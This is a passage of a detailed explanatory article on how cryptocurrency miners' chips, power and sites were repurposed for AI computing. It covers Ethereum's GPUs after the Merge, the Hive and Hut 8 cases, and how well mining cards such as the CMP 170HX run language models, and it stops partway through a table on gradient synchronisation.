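# How cryptocurrency miners became suppliers of computing power for AI

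## What do a crypto mine and an AI data centre each consist of?

Cryptocurrency miners run computers around the clock to earn newly issued digital coins. The larger ones are companies that own specialised chips, contracts for cheap electricity, grid connections and warehouses for the machines. Since 2019 a growing share of this property has moved to artificial intelligence, in two episodes. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped paying miners in September 2022, and the graphics processors that had earned its coins lost their main use. Bitcoin miners, whose chips can only mine, later began to lease their powered sites to AI developers, and the contracts they had announced by August 2026 were worth more than $114 billion. Latent compute is a name for chips, power or sites that somebody built for another purpose but that could serve AI.

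### Mining as repeated guessing

A blockchain is a public ledger that grows one block of transactions at a time. Thousands of computers keep copies of it, and no central authority decides which block comes next. Instead, Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. The first to solve it adds the block and collects a reward, currently 3.125 bitcoins plus transaction fees.

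Miners solve the puzzle by guessing. *Bitcoin proof of work* (Cook, 2025) explains that a miner attaches an arbitrary number, called a nonce, to the new block's data and runs the result twice through a scrambling function, SHA-256. This produces a 256-bit number that looks random. If the number is below a target, the miner wins. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again, because nobody has found a shortcut. Cook compares this to waiting for a login fob that displays random six-digit numbers to show one below 2025, which would take about 494 tries on average. In mid-2025, Bitcoin's target was so low that a winning number had to begin with around 80 zero bits.

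Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 49 mining firms with nearly half of bitcoin's computing power. It puts the whole network at close to 800 quintillion guesses a second, or about 480 sextillion for each block. The software adjusts the target so that a block appears roughly every ten minutes however many machines take part, so adding machines spreads the same number of coins over more guesses.

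Each guess in this lottery is independent of every other, so a mining machine needs nothing from the machine next to it. Failed guesses earn no credit, so a miner who has tried for an hour is no closer to winning than one who has just switched on. A mine that shuts down for an afternoon therefore loses only the guesses it would have made in that time. This is deliberate because, according to the *ASIC FAQ*, an explanation of mining hardware, mining would become concentrated among a few participants if they could not join or leave at any time without penalty.

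### Why bitcoin uses ASICs and Ethereum used GPUs

The first miners used the ordinary processors of home computers. In October 2010 someone released free software for mining on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that do many similar calculations at once. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018) describes the machines hobbyists then built, with five graphics cards hung in the open air over one cheap motherboard and each card drawing about 300 watts. The heat and electrical load soon became too much for a house, and the successful operations moved to warehouses with industrial power rates.

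Bitcoin miners did not use GPUs for long. By 2013 several companies were making application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs, which can only compute one mining puzzle. One early model used a fortieth of the energy of a good GPU for the same number of guesses, even though its maker had used a much older manufacturing process. The gap has since grown. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) gives about 4,000 watts for a billion guesses a second on ordinary processors and about 210 watts on GPUs. Dallaire-Demers (2026), in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, lists a recent ASIC machine, the Antminer S21, at 17.5 joules per trillion guesses. That is 0.0175 watts for a billion guesses a second, or about one 12,000th of the GPU figure.

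ASICs also become outdated quickly. The Antminer S9, an earlier standard machine, uses more than four times as much electricity per guess as the S21. The site and its grid connection stay useful for longer, and these are what bitcoin miners could later offer AI companies.

Ethereum's designers wanted the benefit of building specialised hardware to be as small as possible, according to *Dagger-Hashimoto*, a page of the project's documentation. Each guess at their puzzle, Ethash, required reading from a large body of data in memory, which limited its speed. Ordinary memory chips were already about as good at this as anything a newcomer could design, and GPUs did well because they have fast memory. The manufacturer Bitmain did release an Ethash ASIC in 2018, as *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) notes, but such machines never became prominent. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer,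 Skorik et al., 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022.

In the two largest mining industries, Ethereum miners owned chips that could also run other programs, including AI, while bitcoin miners owned chips that had no other use.

### The layers of a mine, and what AI needs in their place

Below the chips, a mine has several layers of assets, each with a counterpart in an AI data centre. AI work is either training, which builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through it over weeks or months, or inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests.

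| Layer | Bitcoin mine | AI training cluster | AI inference service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | ASICs, each working alone | GPUs or other AI chips, often thousands on one job | The same kinds of chip, with one copy of a model on one or a few servers |
| Racks and network | Rows of cheap machines on a modest internet link | Dense racks with very fast links between chips | Fast links within each copy, and a good connection to users |
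| Building and cooling | Light shed, fans, low security | Chillers or liquid cooling, clean air, strict security | Much the same as for training |
| Grid connection | Large, with little or no backup | Large, with batteries and often generators | Large, with fuller backup |
| Power contract | Cheapest power available, even if supply is sometimes cut | Steady supply, though short pauses are tolerable | Steady supply at all hours |
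| Staff | Electrical and repair crews | Also network, cooling and systems engineers | The same, and on call for outages |
| Financing | Low cost per megawatt, income that swings with the coin | High cost per megawatt, long contracts | High cost per megawatt, income from contracts or usage |

Crypto mines and AI data centres differ most in how their chips work together. Xie and colleagues distinguish data centres that run many independent jobs from supercomputers that run a single tightly coupled computation. Mining is an almost pure example of the first. Training belongs with the second, because the chips split one calculation among them and exchange results at every step, so a slow cable or a dead chip can hold up all the others. Mining needs far less communication between chips. To save money, the hobbyists who built GPU rigs connected each card to the motherboard through a cable with one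 data lane, where the slot had offered eight, and the cards mined as before. Inference falls between the two. A large model may need several closely connected chips, but each copy of the model serves its own users and needs little from the other copies.

Another big difference is that a crypto mine can stop more easily than an AI data centre. Mike Maniscalco, chief technology officer of Applied Digital, a mining host that moved into AI, told the data-centre trade magazine DCD that a mining machine can go from full power to very little within seconds to minutes and later resume where it left off. Grid operators call a customer that can do this an interruptible load, and one that must have power at all times a firm load. The miners in the Cambridge survey reported switching off 888 gigawatt-hours of demand in 2023. Based on their share of the network, that is between 1 and 2% of what they would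 otherwise have used, so they do use this flexibility, but seldom.

Training might be interruptible too, because developers save copies of the half-trained model at intervals, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one after a failure. Maniscalco argues that this in theory lets a training site wind down quickly, lose a little work, and save a lot of money on generators, but concedes that AI customers are used to full backup. Outages also cost money. Faulty transformers shut down Applied Digital's North Dakota site for a long stretch, and the company posted a loss in early 2024. Inference tolerates interruptions less well than training because a user is waiting for the answer.

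Bitcoin mines are bare by comparison. DCD describes thin walls, low security, little redundancy and rows of cheap rigs. The mines can also be almost anywhere, since a guess is worth the same from any location. Crusoe, a company that began as a miner in 2018, put containers of machines beside oil wells and ran them on gas that drillers would otherwise have burned off. AI training also tolerates remote sites fairly well. Inference is more sensitive to distance, but developers now accept poor locations for it when no others have spare power. Industry accounts of staffing vary. Adam Sullivan, chief executive of the miner Core Scientific, says the company needed people from traditional data centres because nobody in mining had run nearly a gigawatt before. Sullivan was selling sites to AI customers at the time, so he had reason to stress this.

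The two businesses differ as much in cost as in engineering. The Cambridge analysis estimates that a mine costs $0.24 million to $1.2 million per megawatt, including machines. It also cites J.P. Morgan's figures of about $9 million per megawatt for a site that hosts customers' AI hardware and about $40 million for a business that sells computing on its own hardware. On the analysis's assumptions, a mine earns back its cost in 1.1 to 2.6 years and a hosting site in 2.7 to 10.8. A miner can therefore bet on coin prices over the next two years, while an AI hosting company needs a long-term tenant. Sullivan speaks of contracts that run for more than 12 years.

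### Megawatts and hashprice

Miners and AI companies both measure sites in megawatts (MW), the rate at which a site can draw electricity. A megawatt drawn for an hour is a megawatt-hour (MWh), the unit in which large customers pay. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. Bitcoin's whole network used about 138 million MWh a year by the Cambridge estimate, or roughly 16 gigawatts running all the time. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) gives preliminary figures for the next edition of that estimate, which would raise this to nearly 22 gigawatts.

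A site's size can be given as its utility capacity, which is the power the grid can deliver to it, or as its IT capacity, which is the smaller amount left for the computers after cooling and electrical losses. The gap between the two is small in a mine that cools its machines with fans and larger in an AI data centre. Corey Needles of Northern Data, another former mining company, told DCD that a 55 MW crypto site would give half that or less after conversion to Tier III, a common standard for data centres with backup. That estimate took into account the space for denser equipment as well as the power, so it is not a general conversion rate. Anyone adding up announced megawatts needs to know which capacity each company is quoting.

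The basic measure of mining is hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One terahash per second (TH/s) is a trillion guesses a second, and one petahash per second (PH/s) is a thousand times more. Hashrates on different puzzles aren't comparable. Ethereum's entire network ran at about 874 TH/s just before it stopped mining, by Kiffer and colleagues' count, and bitcoin's reached 796 million TH/s at the end of 2024, but the difference doesn't show which network had the more useful chips.

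Hashprice is the revenue a miner can expect per unit of hashrate per day. It rises with the price of bitcoin and falls as more machines join the network. At the end of 2024 it was $54.30 per PH/s. One megawatt of machines at the industry's average efficiency (28.2 joules per trillion guesses) produces about 35 PH/s. At that hashprice, those machines earned about $1,920 a day, or $80 per MWh, while the newest machines earned $151 per MWh. The surveyed miners reported a median cost of $55.50 per MWh, including $45 for electricity.

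The margin then shrank. Bitcoin rose above $125,000 in October 2025, but new machines absorbed most of the gain, the price fell back, and hashprice ended the year below $40, according to TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026). At $40, the same megawatt of average machines earns about $59 per MWh, which covers running costs but leaves almost nothing to pay for the machines. Fleets had probably become somewhat more efficient by then, but Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reported that total costs, including overheads and financing, exceeded revenue at most of the listed miners that one industry publication tracks.

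### A short timeline

- 2017: Bitcoin's price climbed from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000 within the year, and new firms rushed into mining.
- 2019: The first miners moved towards cloud computing. CoreWeave, then an Ethereum miner with GPUs in Core Scientific's buildings, began renting out chips for other work.
- 15 September 2022: Ethereum carried out the Merge, its switch from proof of work to proof of stake, a system in which participants deposit coins as security and nobody needs to mine.
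- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and demand for AI chips took off soon afterwards.
- 2024: In April bitcoin's reward halved from 6.25 to 3.125 coins per block, as it does about every four years. The firms in the Cambridge survey still devoted 98% of their power capacity to bitcoin. The first large AI leases followed within months, with Core Scientific as landlord and CoreWeave as tenant.
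- 2026: Leases between miners and AI companies reached the scale of gigawatts.

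## Where did Ethereum's mining GPUs go after September 2022?

After 15 September 2022, owners of Ethereum's mining GPUs could no longer earn ether with them. They could mine a different coin, sell the cards, rent them to people who needed computing power, or switch them off. Only mining leaves a public record, because anyone can work out a network's hashrate from its blocks. It is therefore the best measured of the four options, though the least relevant to AI.

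### Mining other coins

Kiffer and colleagues at ETH Zurich went through the hundred largest proof-of-work coins and picked out those whose hashrate visibly jumped around the date of the Merge. They added two breakaway versions of Ethereum that had kept proof of work, for a total of about 20 coins.

Because these coins use different puzzles, the researchers had to convert every hashrate into its Ethereum equivalent. They compared how fast 12 GPUs popular with miners ran each of the other puzzles with how fast they ran Ethereum's. A typical card made 1.94 guesses at the puzzle of a coin called Ergo in the time it needed for one at Ethereum's, but only 0.48 guesses at Ravencoin's. For each puzzle, the researchers used the highest ratio among the 12 cards. This gives the smallest possible Ethereum equivalent, so their main results are lower bounds.

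Five coins accounted for about 98% of the increase. The team collected block data for these coins from 1 September 2022 to 1 March 2023. To calculate the hashrate at any moment, they added up the difficulty of the blocks found in the previous hour (roughly, the number of guesses that finding them should have taken) and divided by 3,600 seconds.

On the day of the Merge, at least 41% of Ethereum's hashrate moved to other coins. That estimate uses cautious ratios to convert hashrate between coins, and typical ratios give 48%. Well over half of the hashrate that moved went to Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with almost the same mining algorithm, whose hashrate rose from 50 to 308 TH/s.

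The smaller coins could not support so many machines. As with bitcoin, extra machines don't increase the payout, so a sixfold rise in Ethereum Classic's hashrate left each machine with about a sixth of its former share. The spike ended within days, and the hashrate then declined slowly. After five months, the dollars a miner earned for a given amount of computation had settled 87.7% below what Ethereum used to pay. Yet at least 12% of Ethereum's old hashrate was still being used for mining. In online forums, Kiffer and colleagues found miners who were betting on higher coin prices, using the heat from their machines, or carrying on out of conviction.

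The study measures hashrate rather than the number of cards, and a fast card contributes more hashrate than a slow one. A little of the measured hashrate may have come from the few Ethash ASICs, which could also mine Ethereum's offshoots. The method misses coins whose hashrate rose only slightly. Ethereum's own hashrate had also already dropped 18.6% from its record a few months earlier, so some machines had left before the measurements began.

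The bigger gap in the data is what happened to the GPUs that stopped mining. Up to 59% of the hashrate never appeared on another coin, and roughly another 29% appeared but was gone by March. Blockchain records can't show whether the owners sold, stored, scrapped or rented out those machines.

### Resale and rental

Selling to gamers was the obvious option, because most of the popular mining cards were gaming cards, but the evidence that miners did so is mostly indirect. Kiffer and colleagues found that the resale value of the cards they studied fell in the run-up to the Merge. Miners may have been selling in anticipation, but prices would also have fallen if they had only stopped buying. Resale prices also don't measure how many cards were sold.

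Miners' cards could also end up in AI after being sold. In the comments on Slashdot's *Companies Once Focused On Mining Cryptocurrency Pivot To Generative AI*, one anonymous commenter mentions buying several RTX 3090s, which were near the top of Nvidia's gaming range, from a mining company. Another, who claims to have built mining machines by hand, insists that the machines held cheap cards that would never cover their costs in AI. These are anecdotes, and both could be accurate about the companies involved.

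Renting out GPUs through an online marketplace was the most direct route to AI for an owner with no customers. Owners list their machines, and strangers rent them for as long as a job takes. Kiffer and colleagues note that some former Ethereum miners did this, but don't say how many. Counting them would be hard because a listing includes a card's model but not its history. Publicly traded companies have to disclose more, and two that had mined ether said they would turn to AI.

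### Hive's 38,000 Nvidia cards

Hive, a Canadian company, had mined ether since 2017. Its chairman, Frank Holmes, said in CoinDesk's *Hive's Frank Holmes on Expanding Bitcoin Mining in Paraguay* (2025) that it once had 130,000 AMD chips and about 6% of the world's ether mining, and that it replaced many of those chips with Nvidia ones. By 2023 it reported having 38,000 Nvidia cards. It is unclear what happened to the AMD chips, but Nvidia made every model that Hive later listed for AI work.

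Miners had years of warning before the Merge. Sharp recalls in *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, a company newsletter, that for five years the switch was always 6 to 12 months away, which kept competitors out and margins high. Hive still took heavy losses when the switch came. Its quarterly revenue fell from $44 million in spring 2022 to $14 million at the end of the year, partly because the price of bitcoin fell. The company also wrote down the value of its GPUs and other equipment by about $70 million over the financial year.

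Like many other miners, Hive first tried mining other coins. According to Hive Blockchain Technologies' *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2023), its software switched the GPUs to whichever coin paid best, and Hive took the proceeds in bitcoin. About 25 MW of GPUs ran this way after the Merge. That winter, Hive sometimes made more by reselling its Swedish electricity than by mining with it. By the middle of 2023, only 6.5 MW of GPUs were still mining this way.

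Hive Digital Technologies' *Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2024), published after the company changed its name to signal its move into AI, reports that in late 2023 Hive switched 6 MW of power in northern Sweden from its GPUs to new bitcoin ASICs. It took the GPUs offline until it had other work for them. At around 200 watts per card, 6 MW would be about 30,000 cards, or most of Hive's Nvidia fleet.

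Renting out the cards appeared to earn much more than mining with them. By November 2023, mining brought in $50 to $60 for each megawatt-hour the GPUs used, or about $100 a year for a 200-watt card. Hive had by then rented out 500 cards at a combined rate of $1.0 million a year, or $2,000 per card. That is only 23 cents an hour if the card is never idle, but it is still about twenty times what mining brought in.

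However, the cards could not stay in their mining racks. "The only commonality is that GPUs are the workhorses in both cases," Holmes told the Guardian, in an interview that Slashdot quotes. He said Hive had to buy powerful servers, upgrade its networking equipment and move the cards to better data centres. To put another 4,800 of its GPUs to work, Hive spent $6.7 million on 480 servers and $0.8 million on networking and storage, or about $1,560 per card.

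Hive housed these servers in other companies' data centres in Montreal and Stockholm, so it reused its mining buildings even less than its racks. In the last quarter of 2023, the business took in $1.1 million and cost $1.2 million to operate, before depreciation.

The cards Hive used for AI were also better suited to it than most mining cards. They were the A4000, A5000 and A40, workstation and data-centre models with 16, 24 and 48 gigabytes of memory. Hive had earlier spent $22 million upgrading its miners from 4 gigabytes of memory to 8, which was enough to mine ether. Customers on the rental marketplaces mostly used the newer cards to run language models and to fine-tune them (adapt a finished model with extra training).

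In July 2023 Hive's chief executive, Aydin Kilic, hoped to earn $100 million a year from GPU computing, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*. At $2,000 per card, the whole fleet would have earned only $76 million a year. Servers and networking for all of it would have cost close to $60 million at the price Hive had paid.

Actual revenue is much lower, as the table shows. The figure for the year to March 2024 comes from Quartr's *HIVE Digital Technologies (HIVE) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2026), those for the next two years from a Hive release, and the latest quarter's from Pulse 2.0's *HIVE Digital Technologies Reveals $110 Million Of Active And Contracted GPU Cloud*. The two 2025 GPU counts come from two editions of Hive Digital Technologies' *Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2025), one for the period to December 2024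 and the other for the period to September 2025.

| Period | Revenue from AI and other rented computing | GPUs in this use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year to March 2023 | $0.2 million | No count given |
| Year to March 2024 | $3.4 million | 500 in 2023, with servers for 4,800 more installed by February 2024 |
| Year to March 2025 | $10.0 million | About 4,000 (February 2025) |
| Year to March 2026 | $19.5 million | About 5,000 (November 2025) |
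| Latest quarter reported by August 2026 | $7.1 million | About 5,500 (August 2026) |

Revenue grew almost sixfold from the year ending March 2024 to the year ending March 2026, but the old mining cards probably contributed little. In early 2024 Hive bought 96 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and it later added H200s, their successors. By November 2025 its list of models no longer included the A4000, which had the least memory. Hive attributes the latest year's growth to the new H200s and to strong demand on the rental marketplaces.

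The income per chip supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 Hive's 5,500 working GPUs were earning at a rate of $35 million a year, or about $6,400 each, more than three times what each of the first 500 cards had brought in. Demand for AI computing had also grown, so the new chips may not explain all of the difference. But if the old cards had been easy to rent at $2,000 a year each, Hive would have had good reason to buy servers for the rest of them, and it bought new GPUs instead.

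New AI chips also took more skill to install than mining machines. Holmes told CoinDesk that Hive needed six hours to unpack a delivery of bitcoin miners and plug them in, but six weeks to get H100s working.

Pulse 2.0 reports that Hive's active and contracted computing rental business is worth about $110 million a year, enough to reach Kilic's $100 million. But $75 million of that comes from a three-year deal with the Canadian telecoms company Bell, in support of the AI developer Cohere, and was not yet live in August. Hive is still mostly a bitcoin miner. In the year to March 2026, mining brought in $278 million, about 14 times as much as rented computing, and the data centres Hive used for AI drew less than 1% of the company's power in October 2025.

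Hive never published a count of the mining cards that moved to AI, but its figures give a rough upper limit. Servers for 5,300 cards would have held 14% of the 38,000. The 4,000 GPUs running in early 2025 included the H100s, so at most about 3,900 were older cards, or 10% of the 38,000. A few more may have done AI work earlier and then been retired. If the AMD chips count as part of the fleet, the share is far smaller.

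### Hut 8 starts again with new chips

Hut 8, another company with Canadian roots, had a more modest plan for its ether-mining machines. Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* reported that the company installed 180 Nvidia GPUs at a data centre in British Columbia in August 2022. They mined ether for the few weeks until Ethereum mining ended, after which Hut 8 intended to use them for AI, machine learning or visual effects.

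Hut 8 built its later AI business on H100s rather than these cards. In September 2024 it announced the first revenue from a new GPU rental business, which ran on 1,000 H100s in a Chicago data centre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the supercomputers, and two outside firms helped design and set up the cluster. The customer, which offers cloud computing to AI developers, agreed to fixed payments for five years plus a share of revenue.

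The *Compute* page on Hut 8's website gives the company's GPU computing power in June 2025 as 1,000 H100s, the same number as at the launch. That figure includes none of the 180 cards from British Columbia. By 2026, Hut 8's main AI business was leasing data centres to tenants who supply their own chips.

Hut 8 had owned GPUs, employed people who could run them, and announced in advance that it would reuse them. But when it built a rental business two years later, it bought different chips and put them in someone else's building. At most, it carried over some experience and the ability to raise money.

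### How many cards reached AI?

There is no good count of where Ethereum's mining GPUs went. The closest thing to an industry-wide figure is Bitpro Consulting's estimate that 5 to 15% of crypto GPUs could be repurposed for AI and related work. Bloomberg published the estimate, and Cryptonewz's *Hive Blockchain Shifts Focus to AI, Rebrands as Hive Digital Technologies* repeats it. It is a judgement about what was possible in 2023, and owners may have converted fewer.

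Hive's share of roughly a tenth falls in the middle of that range, but Hive was unusually well placed. It owned workstation and data-centre cards, could raise money on the stock market to buy servers for them, and had told its shareholders that it planned to move into AI. A typical ether miner had gaming cards and none of these advantages.

Probably less than a tenth of Ethereum's mining cards, and perhaps only a few percent, went into commercial AI work. This estimate is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how many cards were sold second-hand to students, hobbyists and small firms who then ran AI models on them. Those cards would not appear in any company's accounts.

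## How well can mining chips run AI models?

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, including the parameters, or weights, that the model learned in training. A chip for AI has to multiply quickly and hold the weights in memory it can read fast. If the model is too big for one chip, the chip also needs fast links to others. Bitcoin ASICs have none of these features. The GPUs used to mine Ethereum have fast memory, but vary in how quickly they multiply and how fast their links to other chips are.

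### Why bitcoin ASICs cannot do it

Bitcoin's scrambling function, SHA-256, is a fixed sequence of additions, logical operations and bit rotations. *EIP 1057*, a proposal to replace Ethereum's own puzzle, explains how an ASIC exploits this kind of fixed sequence. For every operation, a GPU must fetch an instruction, decode it, read the data, do the calculation and write the result back. An ASIC has the whole sequence laid out in transistors and wires, so it skips nearly all of that work. A bitcoin chip consists of many copies of this circuit and exchanges very little data with the outside.

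A mining ASIC built for SHA-256 lacks the hardware to run AI models, and new software can't fix that. It can't be reprogrammed, it has no circuits for multiplication because SHA-256 doesn't use it, and it has too little memory to hold gigabytes of model weights.

In PC Gamer's *Ever-opportunistic bitcoin miners in the US*, the investor Meltem Demirors says that miners who convert a mine into an AI facility keep the building and its power supply but remove the mining machines, and the tenant brings GPUs for the AI work.

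*Toward Thermodynamic Reservoir Computing* (2026) proposes using the chips themselves, by running discarded ASICs under abnormal conditions and exploiting their physical behaviour. In reservoir computing, researchers feed a signal into a complicated physical system and train only a simple program that interprets the system's response. The paper explicitly does not claim that ASICs can perform general-purpose computation, and its method would not let them run an existing language model.

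### Ethereum's puzzle, step by step

Ethash made very different demands on a chip. Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, the official specification, sets out what a miner does for each attempt:

1. Scramble the block's header and the nonce into a 64-byte seed. Two copies of the seed form a 128-byte working value, the mix.
2. Use the seed and the mix to calculate a position in a large dataset, and read the 128 bytes stored there.
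3. Blend those bytes into the mix with some simple arithmetic. Then return to step 2, until the miner has made 64 reads.
4. Compress the mix to 32 bytes, scramble it together with the seed, and compare the result with the target.

The dataset started at one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) and grew by about 8 mebibytes every 30,000 blocks. Ethereum had produced about 15.5 million blocks by the Merge, so the dataset had reached about 5 gibibytes. This is why Hive had to replace its 4-gigabyte cards. The dataset is too large to fit inside a processor, so every read has to go to the card's memory.

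The position of each read depends on the data from the previous one, so a single attempt is slow. *Ethash Kernel*, documentation from the programmable-chip maker Xilinx, describes solving this by working on a large batch of attempts at once, so that the memory always has requests to serve. The memory's bandwidth, the number of bytes it can deliver per second, then limits the speed.

The CMP 170HX, a mining card that Nvidia released in 2021, provides a check on this. KitGuru reported that the card made 164 million attempts a second while drawing 250 watts. Each attempt reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes, so the card was reading about 1,343 gigabytes (GB) per second, or 90% of its memory's maximum of 1,493 GB per second.

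Ethash needs little besides memory, so an ASIC built for it could drop most of a GPU and keep only a memory interface and a small circuit for the calculations. The Ethereum proposal puts the possible efficiency gain at about 2 times, compared with about 1,000 times for bitcoin's puzzle. Such a chip would be useless for AI too. The proposal also says that ASICs may have supplied as much as 40% of Ethereum's hashrate at the time, whereas Kiffer and colleagues say their use was not prominent. The proposal argued for a new puzzle that would shut ASICs out, so the 40% is probably best read as an upper limit.

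### Which AI jobs depend on bandwidth

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read practically all the model's weights from memory. A small model with 1.54 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 3.1 GB. The CMP 170HX could read that much from memory about 485 times a second, so a single user could get at most about 485 tokens a second. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating 485 tokens takes only about 1.5 trillion operations, while GPUs of that generation can do tens of trillions a second.

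Reading the user's prompt is different because the model has all the tokens from the start and can process them together. For a 512-token prompt, the card reads the weights once, in about 2 milliseconds, and then does 1.6 trillion operations, which take 32 milliseconds even at 50 trillion operations a second. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed, and the fast memory is mostly idle.

Training resembles prompt reading but takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. Commercial inference falls between generation and prompt reading. A service that answers many users at once can use the weights for all of those users each time it reads them from memory, so it needs more arithmetic for the same memory bandwidth than a model serving one person at home.

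Mining cards should therefore do best at generating text for a few users and worse at prompts and training.

### Testing the CMP 170HX

The CMP 170HX is a good card for testing this prediction. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a hobbyist's review by niconiconi, points out that it is essentially a variant of the A100, Nvidia's top data-centre GPU at the time. Nvidia kept the memory bandwidth that miners wanted, but cut the capacity to 8 GB and slowed the arithmetic.

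In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), Xing, an independent researcher, tested one of these cards to see whether discarded mining cards could ease the shortage that American export controls had caused in China.

The first tests measured arithmetic in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations a second on numbers with a fractional part. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), the card reached 0.39 TFLOPS, about 1/32 of what the hardware should have been capable of. Nvidia had slowed down one instruction, fused multiply-add, which neural networks constantly use to multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step.

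At niconiconi's suggestion, Xing changed a compiler setting so that programs would do the multiplication and the addition separately. This raised the speed to about 6.2 TFLOPS, half the theoretical figure and about the most the change could achieve, since each pair of operations now takes two instructions. Simple benchmarks suggested that 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) was not restricted, and in theory the card could reach about 50 TFLOPS. But PyTorch, which most researchers use to build their models, reached only about 6.3 TFLOPS.

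Xing ran six versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model used in the example above. Some stored the weights at full precision, and others compressed them to a few bits each. The card read prompts of 512 tokens and generated 128 tokens. For comparison, Xing scaled down an A100's results, using the ratio of processing blocks (70 to 108) for reading prompts and the ratio of memory bandwidths for generating text.

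The card read prompts at only 14 to 45% of the scaled A100 speed, even with the compiler change. It generated text at 39 to 78%, which is closer, as expected from the bandwidth argument, but still well short. The compiler change sped up generation for the compressed models, which suggests that slow arithmetic was also limiting them, because a chip has to unpack compressed weights before using them. Xing suspects that prompt reading was slow because the software could not use the card's tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

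In half of the formats, the card generated at least as many tokens per watt as Xing estimated for an A100. The compiler change made the heavily compressed models faster but less efficient.

The percentages are rough because they come from a single-author test of one card and one very small model. The scaled A100 results also only approximate how an unrestricted CMP 170HX would perform.

### The limits Nvidia added

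In 2026 hobbyists removed many of the restrictions, which showed how much of the poor result came from Nvidia's choices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported in August that a software modification raised the usable memory from 8 GB to 64 GB. Nvidia had made these cards from A100 chips that failed its quality standards, and had switched off much of the memory.

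A user on Nvidia's developer forum rented eight unlocked cards in July and posted the results in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. FP32 speed was 12.6 TFLOPS, which is the full theoretical speed and 32 times that of the locked card. With the tensor cores working, FP16 speed was 163 TFLOPS, about half of an A100's official maximum. Some 8-bit arithmetic was still slow, and the link between each card and its computer still carried only about 1 GB per second.

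By November, a permanent hardware modification had gone further. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Land found 80 GB of working memory on nine of ten cards. In one FP16 benchmark, a modified card reached 85.9 TFLOPS, compared with 72.5 for an ordinary A100. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) cautions that the claim to beat the A100 is based on that benchmark alone. The benchmark doesn't measure the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in a language model.

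The price of these cards fell from $4,000 or more in 2021 to about $250 in August 2026, so for a while they were a bargain for anyone willing to modify them. But they are rare. Xing estimates that Nvidia sold between 12,000 and 37,000, based on its revenue and some guesses about the sales mix. Most Ethereum miners used gaming cards, which have no hidden memory to unlock.

### Gaming cards in a mining rig

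The 12 cards that Kiffer and colleagues used to convert hashrates give an idea of what miners owned. Seven have between 8 and 11 GB of memory, three have 16 GB, and only two, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A5000, have 24 GB. Only four have tensor cores, and Nvidia may have limited how fast even those four do arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* describes a limit on Nvidia's gaming cards that hackers removed in October 2026.

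A card's memory limits which models it can run. With weights compressed to four bits each, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB, so it fits on an 8 GB card with room for the conversation. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB for its weights alone, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 GB.

Training needs far more memory than running a model. Standard methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, because they keep corrections and running averages alongside the weights. An 8 GB card can therefore train a model with at most half a billion parameters this way, and fewer in practice, because the calculations also need memory. Even the small Qwen model would need about 25 GB, slightly more than an RTX 3090 has. People can fine-tune larger models on such cards by freezing most of the weights and training a small add-on.

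The rest of the rig is also poorly suited to AI. Miners chose its processor and main memory to hand out puzzles to the cards, and each card often has only one data lane, which was enough for mining. Nvidia also gave some of its mining cards few lanes. Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Mining Version of RTX 2080 Ti Crippled By PCIe Lanes in Gaming Test* describes a card that had nearly as many cores as a top gaming model but did badly in games because Nvidia had removed most of its lanes.

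A slow link is a minor problem when the whole model fits on one card. At 1 GB per second, a 4 GB model loads in four seconds, and after that the link carries only the text of questions and answers. A slow link is a much bigger problem when several cards have to work together.

### Synchronising a model over a thin link

In the simplest form of joint training, each card holds a copy of the model and processes different text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry per parameter. The cards must average their gradients before the next step so that the copies stay identical.

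For the 1.54-billion-parameter model, the gradient takes up 3.1 GB at two bytes per entry. When eight cards average their gradients the usual way, by passing pieces around a ring, each card sends and receives 1.75 times that amount, or about 5.4 GB. The table shows how long this takes at each link's full speed. The data-centre speeds are half those in *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gives totals for both directions.

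| Link | GB per second, each way | Time to average the gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home internet, 100 megabits per second | 0.0125 | About 7 minutes |
| CMP 170HX to its computer | 1 | 5.4 seconds |
| Between V100s (2018) in one server | 150 | 0.04 seconds |
| Between A100s (2020) in one server | 300 | 0.02 seconds |
| Between B200s, a recent model | 900 | 0.006 seconds |

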